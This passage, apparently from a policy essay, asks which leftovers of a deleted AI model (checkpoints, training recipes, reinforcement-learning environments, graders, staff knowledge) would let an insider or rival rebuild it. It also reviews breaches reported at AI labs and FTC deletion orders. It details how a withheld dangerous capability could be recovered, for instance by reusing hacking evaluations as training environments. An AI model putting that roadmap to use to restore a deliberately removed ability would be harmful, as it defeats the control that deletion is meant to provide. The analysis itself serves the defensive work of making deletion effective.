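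Hugging Face's *gpt2 124m ckpt* describes another small rebuild, which cost about $27. The rebuild matched GPT-2 overall on five multiple-choice tests but was clearly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 34.4 compared with GPT-2's 25.4. Its maker attributes this to different training data rather than weaker capability. That distinction doesn't matter much to someone deleting a model, because a rebuild trained on different text may lack a dangerous skill that depends on a particular kind of text, whatever its average score.

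Some differences appear only after further training. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, trained a model almost as good as the smallest GPT-2 in just over 48 hours on his own consumer graphics card. He later trained three versions that predicted his test text better than OpenAI's weights did. He then fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions and had another AI model grade their answers. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, reports that his three versions scored 17 to 21 and OpenAI's small model scored 26. He treats a point or two as noise, so the gap looks real, but he has not yet found the cause.

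### What each leftover contributed

Karpathy's public list of nanochat records allows a rough comparison, because the machine stayed the same while he and others changed the method.

| Change | Training time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, with a slightly larger model trained on less text | 3.04 to 2.91 hours | 4 percent |
| Larger batches | 2.91 to 2.76 hours | 5 percent |
| Different training text | 2.76 to 2.02 hours | 27 percent |
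| Changes found by AI agents | 2.02 to 1.65 hours | 18 percent |

Data selection saved the most, though part of the 27 percent saving may come from stopping closer to the target, since the CORE score fell from 0.2602 to 0.2571. The choice was also hard to guess. Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* reports that Karpathy had tried three other well-known collections, and all made the results worse. A thief who knew which collection worked could have skipped those experiments without stealing any text, because all four are public.

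Nobody needed OpenAI's training code to rebuild GPT-2, and better code can reduce the amount of training data required. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* describes a rewritten trainer that reaches the same prediction error as Karpathy's 2024 version with 5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. Some of this reduction comes from changes to the architecture, so the original architecture was not essential either.

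The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is just as easy to replace, and nanochat trains its own. But without the original tokenizer, a thief who has a deleted teacher model's stored probability lists doesn't know which token each number belongs to.

Karpathy used GPT-3, a later model, as a guide for the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. Summify's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*, a summary of his lecture, describes settings close to those of GPT-3, whose paper gives more detail than GPT-2's. If a developer deletes details about one model, documents about a related model can therefore supply them.

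A complete list of settings leaves out what people did when something went wrong. Karpathy planned to train the large GPT-2 for 400,000 steps. Hugging Face's *gpt2 1558M final4 hf* records that the run became unstable and failed around step 330,000. He was about to lose his computing time, so he went back to the checkpoint from step 300,000 and steadily lowered the learning rate until step 330,000. Someone who had only his original command might have repeated the failure. Large developers keep logs of such decisions, and those logs belong on the list of files to delete.

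Code and settings can also survive deletion. Software teams store files in version-control systems such as Git, which keep every earlier version. If an engineer deletes a settings file, it disappears from the current version but stays in the history, and normally in every colleague's copy of the history.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

A developer that kept all its data and code could train the model again and still not get the old weights back. One reason is that training starts from random weights. For example, a network might have just two weights, a and b, and output a × b × input, when the correct output is 6 times the input. If training starts with both weights at 1, both rise to about 2.45. If it starts with both at −1, both fall to about −2.45. The two networks give the same output for every input, even though their weights are different.

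Many different sets of weights can make a large model produce the same results. In the smallest GPT-2, each layer has a block of 3,072 units that can be reordered without changing the result, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The number of possible orders for one layer has more than 9,000 digits. Training needs to find only one of the many good sets of weights, so a rebuilt model can have similar ability without having the same weights.

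The order of the data also affects the final weights. Each batch adjusts the weights left by the previous one, so swapping two batches changes both adjustments. Developers shuffle the data using a random seed, a number that determines the order, and usually set the starting weights with a second seed. An engineer with both seeds and the same software can reproduce the starting weights and the data order exactly.

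That leaves the rounding errors mentioned earlier, which depend on the order of addition. Imagine a chip that keeps four digits:

(1.000 + 0.0004) + 0.0004 = 1.000

1.000 + (0.0004 + 0.0004) = 1.001

In the first line, rounding erases each small number before the next one is added. Engineers can force a fixed order on identical hardware, but this slows training, and they rarely do it for large runs. Even for nanochat's small model, Karpathy promises only nearly identical results when it is trained on one chip instead of eight.

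Repeating the original training run exactly would not help a thief much. It takes as much computing as the first run, and with the same amount of computing the thief could use newer methods to train a better model.

### What a 2026 model needs besides web text

The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model took about 830,000 times as much computation as the nanochat run of January 2026. The people who rebuilt GPT-2 also benefited from seven years of progress in chips and methods. If training costs fell 2.5-fold a year, the rate Karpathy gives, rebuilding a one-year-old model would still cost 40 percent of the original price.

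The larger difference is in the training material. GPT-2 had no post-training, and it learned from text that anyone could collect. A current model also learns from reinforcement learning environments. Each has a task, a place to carry it out and a grader that decides the reward. A programming environment might include a copy of a software project with a known bug, an isolated computer where the model can edit and run the code, and a set of hidden tests.

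DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training the model to act with tools. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes more than 3,000 real software tools and over 20,000 artificial ones, which it used to produce training examples. Software generated much of this material, so a rival with a good model of its own could make something similar. (If the deleted model wrote it, the material also counts as stored outputs.)

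Tasks written by experts take longer to replace. If a specialist needs eight hours to write and check each task, 5,000 tasks take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. The recovery cost doesn't include this time, so deleting the tasks can delay a rival by months without changing that percentage.

Public material can help to partly rebuild common skills. An early nanochat model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 4.6 to 7.6 percent after reinforcement learning, according to a copy of the project on GitHub. Those are poor scores, but the problems and their answers are free to download, and a grader only has to compare two numbers. A thief trying to rebuild a rare and dangerous skill may find no public tasks to train on.

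The developer's safety team may have built the best training environments. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network needs a practice network, a goal and an automatic check for success, which are also the three parts of a training environment. Anyone who obtained the test could use it to train a new model to break into networks. The team will want to keep the test for future models, which means it needs the same protection as the weights did.

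Graders need a separate check because some are language models. If the developer fine-tuned a grader from the deleted model, the grader contains most of the deleted weights and is a derivative of that model, even if it isn't labelled as one.

Records of failed experiments help a rival avoid repeating them. Developers seldom publish such records, although DeepSeek's R1 report has a section on two methods that did not work. Automated search can replace some of this knowledge. Blockchain News reports that Karpathy's AI agents made 110 changes to nanochat in about 12 hours, and RepoPilot links the later speed records to that automated work. But a quick nanochat trial takes about five minutes, while experiments on a large model can occupy part of a cluster for days, so a record of failures is much more useful for large models.

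### What the staff know

Deleting files does not erase what employees remember about which data helped, which settings failed and roughly how the finished model was made. Karpathy's rebuilds may have benefited from such knowledge. He worked at OpenAI again in 2023 and early 2024, and on the nanochat page he thanks Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, for advice. Thomas and the makers of the small rebuilds are not known to have had such connections, but they could learn from Karpathy's published code and lectures.

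A developer can bind its staff to secrecy, but it usually can't stop them from joining a competitor. California, where many of the companies are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. A developer can, however, limit how many people learn the whole training recipe.

At OpenAI that number may have been large. In November 2026 Reuters cited five unnamed people familiar with the company's practices, in an investigation that NDTV republished. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They also said the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in the chat service Slack.

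OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, that it had restricted access to sensitive work, and that the shared repository lacks the weights and some of its code. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI said "much" rather than "all", and the shared repository could still contain important details. The security firm Hacktron AI says its researchers reached that repository in July. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), the break-in took three people less than 72 hours and under $3,000 worth of AI use.

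In October the start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. It claimed access to meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages, including channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security.

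Cathedral sells cybersecurity and Anthropic has its reputation to protect, so neither is neutral. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another company who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something big. Nobody has published the messages, so outsiders can't judge whether they would help anyone rebuild a model. A developer planning a deletion should still search its chat archives and meeting transcripts, because staff often explain there why they chose a setting, while the code shows only the setting.

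In the third case, which went to trial, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and he is appealing.

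According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the material described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. The department does not mention weights. Ding had founded a company in China, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated for it, which said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document was a sales pitch, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he could replicate the platform.

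Google uses the same chips and software to train all its large models, so it could not delete files like Ding's along with any one model. The files would mainly help a rival that doesn't already know how to run a large cluster.

### What the recipe saves the insider and the rival

If only data, code and knowledge survive, either actor has to repeat the training, so the recovery cost with the original methods is about 100 percent of the original training cost. The insider could not retrain the invented model, but could train a model at GPT-2's level in about two hours on their one server. Deleting a small, old model therefore gives little protection, even against someone who has never seen its files.

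The insider can still take the recipe to a new employer, and the recipe can be short. All of nanochat is about 8,000 lines of code, according to Willison (2025). A frontier developer's code is far longer, but the important decisions might fit in a few pages of notes.

The rival needs 104 days for the base model and perhaps 18 more for post-training, with or without the leftovers, though a better recipe could shorten that. Changes to nanochat between late January and early March 2026 cut its training time by a third, and a similar cut would save the rival about 35 days of pre-training. An established developer probably knows most of the techniques already and would save less. If its own methods are as good as the deleted model's, the old code saves it no computing.

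A team rebuilding the model would save more time by having the files it can't collect from the web or work out with a few small trials, such as the environments, expert-written tasks and graders for the dangerous skill. A developer can also delete or lock away these files without disrupting its other models, which it can't do with its general training code.

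## What deletion orders have named: the FTC cases

When a legal order requires a company to delete a model, the order's wording determines which files count, a choice the company could make itself if it were deleting the model voluntarily. In the United States, most of that wording comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Since 2019 the FTC has ordered several companies to delete models, usually because they had obtained or kept the training data unlawfully. None of these orders targeted a model for being too capable. Lawyers call the remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement (disgorgement means giving up the profits of a wrong).

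### Two definitions of what must go

The first case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data from tens of millions of Facebook users to train software for targeting advertisements. The data came from an app, GSRApp, and the FTC found that the company had deceived the app's users. In November 2019 the FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated from it "in whole or in part".

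Everalbum, the company in the second case, ran a photo-storage app called Ever and trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that it misled users about this and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its "Affected Work Product". The term means "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information, including pictures of faces, from the app's users.

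The first definition is broader because it covers information as well as tools. The second does not cover a file that is neither a model nor an algorithm, so that file is exempt unless another clause names it. The FTC named face embeddings, ordering Everalbum to delete those of all users who had not expressly agreed to them. A face embedding is a list of numbers that recognition software calculates from a picture, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. In the terms used for language models, these embeddings are stored outputs.

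*The Deletion Remedy*, by the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), documents how the wording has kept changing. A 2023 order against the camera maker Ring excused any deletion that was "technically infeasible", an exception that a company with poorly tracked backups might try to use. A 2024 order against the data broker X-Mode covered "any model, algorithm or derived data", so it again included stored outputs. In a 2023 case about children's voice recordings, the FTC let Amazon keep its existing models and only barred it from using deleted recordings in future training.

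### Certificates of deletion in the Cambridge Analytica affair

Before the FTC's order, people involved had already certified that the Facebook data was deleted. Facebook learned from a newspaper in December 2015 that Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher behind GSRApp, had passed the data on, and it asked everyone who had received it to delete it. Facebook told US senators in written answers in 2018 that Kogan signed a certificate of deletion in June 2016 and that Alexander Nix signed one in April 2017 for SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent group.

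Facebook relied on these certificates until March 2018, when newspapers reported that copies still existed. It then sent auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, asked them to leave so that it could search the office itself. In July 2018 the ICO reported signs that parts of the data had reached other parties and other computer systems, and said this cast doubt on the certificates. It fined Facebook £500,000 that October, partly for not doing enough to ensure that the holders had deleted the data. Facebook later dropped its appeal without admitting liability.

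Even someone who honestly certifies deletion can account only for the copies they know about. Kogan could vouch for his own computers, but he could not know what SCL's staff had copied.

The FTC's order was stricter. Cambridge Analytica had ten days to delete everything and to name each person with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. It had to confirm the deletion within 30 days in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency could copy the company's files and demand its passwords. The deadlines did not apply to material that the ICO or another authority was holding as evidence. The company had to delete that material within ten days of getting it back.

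Research Live (2019) pointed out that the effect of the order was unclear because Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. In a separate settlement that the FTC announced in July 2019, Kogan and Nix agreed to delete the data and related work product.

### How Everalbum had to show compliance

Everalbum had to send a sworn statement that it had deleted its models, followed by a sworn compliance report after one year. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the FTC promised, at an advocacy group's request, to publish the compliance report. The company also had to keep records showing its compliance and let the agency interview its staff. If another law or a court required it to keep a file, as happened with OpenAI's chat logs, it had to describe the file and give the reason for keeping it. Once that requirement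 ended, the company had 30 days to delete the file and swear that it had done so.

These duties concern documents and testimony. The order does not require a list of every copy, a fingerprint of the deleted files or an outside inspection of the storage, and it sets no technical standard for erasing a disk. An employee who honestly overlooks a backup has not committed perjury, although the company may still owe civil penalties for violating the order. A sworn statement may be enough for a few face recognition models, but when a large language model has copies at several sites, the statement is reliable only if the inventory of those copies is complete, and the order leaves that inventory to the company.

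### The Everalbum wording applied to a large model

Suppose the FTC found that the developer of the invented 400-billion-parameter model had unlawfully trained it on customers' private conversations, and issued an order that used the Everalbum wording but replaced biometric information with "conversations". The table gives a plain reading of that order's text. A court might read it differently, and no court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote.

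| Leftover | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backups of the final weights | Clearly | Each one is the model |
| Full training states | Clearly | They contain the master weights |
| The optimizer's two averages alone | Arguable | The training data shaped them, but nobody can run them as a model |
| Quantized copies | Clearly | Rounding does not change what the developer trained the model on |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | Clearly, if the developer holds them | Their weights come largely from the affected training |
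| Adapters stored separately | Arguable | Their own training data may be lawful, but they were fitted to affected weights |
| Checkpoints from after the first conversation | Clearly | Each is a model developed partly from the conversations |
| Checkpoints from before it | Missed | The conversations had no part in them |
| Distilled students | Arguable, or clearly if they also learned from the conversations | A student may have seen only the teacher's outputs |
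| Stored outputs | Missed | They are neither models nor algorithms |
| Training data | Partly | Everalbum had to delete photos only from closed accounts |
| Code and settings | Mostly missed | Settings tuned on the conversations are arguable |
| Staff knowledge | Missed | Nobody can delete it |

The Cambridge Analytica wording would require deletion in several of these cases. The optimizer's averages are certainly information that originated partly from the data, and adapters, student models and stored outputs probably are too. The wording would still not cover the early checkpoints, the lawful data or most of the code.

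How many checkpoints a developer can keep depends on when the model first saw the unlawful material. If the conversations make up 0.1 percent of an evenly shuffled set of documents, a first batch of 4,000 documents has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one, so practically every checkpoint has to be deleted. But if the unlawful material is a single blog post that the model saw once, it could appear anywhere in the run. A developer that logged the order of its data could go back to the last checkpoint before the post and continue training without it. If the post came 90 percent of the way through, this would take about 10 percent of the original pre-training compute.

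That outcome is reasonable for a privacy violation, but if the aim was to remove a dangerous skill, the same procedure would bring it back.

The order has a similar gap for training data. Everalbum had to destroy its models, but it could keep the photos of users who still had accounts and train new face recognition models on them if those users expressly agreed. The consent rule does not apply to products offered only outside the United States.

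Copies held by other organizations are even harder for an order to reach. Everalbum's order binds the company, its staff and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them. It probably wouldn't bind a business customer that had earlier bought the face recognition software and ran it independently. In 2024 the FTC went further and required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell outside companies that had received its customers' images to delete the images and any models trained on them.

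### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. He gives the example of Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.000009 percent of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require deleting GPT-4, though most of its value has nothing to do with Shakespeare. So would the unlawful use of one 500-word blog post. He thinks this would discourage useful investment and give people with small claims enormous leverage in settlement talks.

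He also argues that the word "disgorgement" is misleading, because a court that orders disgorgement tries to take only the profit attributable to the wrong, while model deletion takes everything. He accepts that the remedy was plausibly reasonable in the FTC's early cases, where the companies had built specialised tools largely from the unlawful data. He also grants that deleting only the data is too weak, partly because a company can use the model it keeps to help train the next one.

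In his proposed test, a court would first ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. Even if that share was small, deletion could still be right, depending on how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer from the loss, and whether a milder remedy such as unlearning would work. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, replies that deletion is attractive partly because it lets courts avoid putting a price on a privacy violation, which they find hard, and that the first step would bring this problem back. Pricing one part of a training set could be just as hard.

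Kaminski's objection is a good one. The milder remedies also have a technical weakness, because a little fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. A court that chose unlearning over deletion would want evidence that the unlearning lasts, at least where the harm comes from what the model can do.

### Models made by many hands

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), Christina Lee raises a different objection to the remedy, that one company rarely makes and runs an AI system alone. A shop's security camera might send pictures to one company's face detector and then to another's matching service, while corrections from the shop's staff are used to train a third model. Deleting a model in such a chain can leave the wrongdoer unaffected. Rite Aid bought its face recognition from suppliers and did not develop models, so an order to delete models had little effect on it. Deletion can also hurt bystanders.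 If a hiring tool built on a general language model discriminates against women, destroying the language model would also disable an email summariser built on it, even if the summariser caused no harm.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) supports her description of the industry. It finds that AI supply chains lack the separable parts and spare capacity that would make a failure easy to isolate and correct.

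A case from 2026 fits her first point closely. The dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy in 2014 by giving about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. According to HaystackID's *FTC's OkCupid Action Reframes AI Training Data as a Consumer Protection Issue*, the FTC's settlement with OkCupid and its owner carried no fine and imposed a 20-year order that bans misleading statements about data and requires records and reports. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. The certificate came almost twelve years after the transfer, which is a long period over which to trace every model and copy.

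Lee distinguishes two remedies that share a name. The first is deleting a model because of how someone obtained its data. The second, which resembles a product recall, is removing a model because using it causes harm, even if its developer made it lawfully. Kaminski finds the distinction convincing and notes that Lee accepts the second remedy where the offence is egregious or the possible harm is great. A frontier model that its developer never released could meet that condition. Lee's concern for bystanders also carries less weight in that case, because few outsiders depend on the model.

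### The Anthropic book settlement

Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books reached a settlement that requires the company to delete only stored files. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with any copies made from them.

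The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any model. The Everalbum wording would have required it to delete every model trained even partly on those files. The settlement is narrower because the judge had ruled against the library but not the training. In its complaint against OpenAI, The New York Times asks for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its articles.

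### Starting from the data or from the danger

All these remedies trace wrongly obtained or used material to the files made from it. A developer that withholds a dangerous model has to look instead for whatever could restore the dangerous ability, and this search finds different files. Under the Everalbum wording, the developer must delete a small spam filter trained on the unlawfully obtained conversations, though it endangers nobody, but may keep a set of expert-written hacking tasks that could help to restore the ability. If the developer obtained all its data lawfully, the FTC's definitions cover no files.

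Recalls are based on danger, but recall law was designed for products. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities order the recall of an AI system. It defines recall as returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. None of these measures clearly requires the provider to erase its own weights, and returning the system would give the provider another copy.

An order aimed at an ability would need its own definition of what to delete. It could cover every file that, together with whatever else the company keeps, would let someone regain the named ability using less than a stated share of the original training compute. That would include the base model, late checkpoints and test transcripts, whatever data they came from. Compliance would also be harder to certify. Everalbum could check its training records to see which models had used the photos. But to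 show that a remaining file falls outside this definition, a developer would have to try to recover the ability from it, and a failed attempt might only mean that the developer did not try hard enough.
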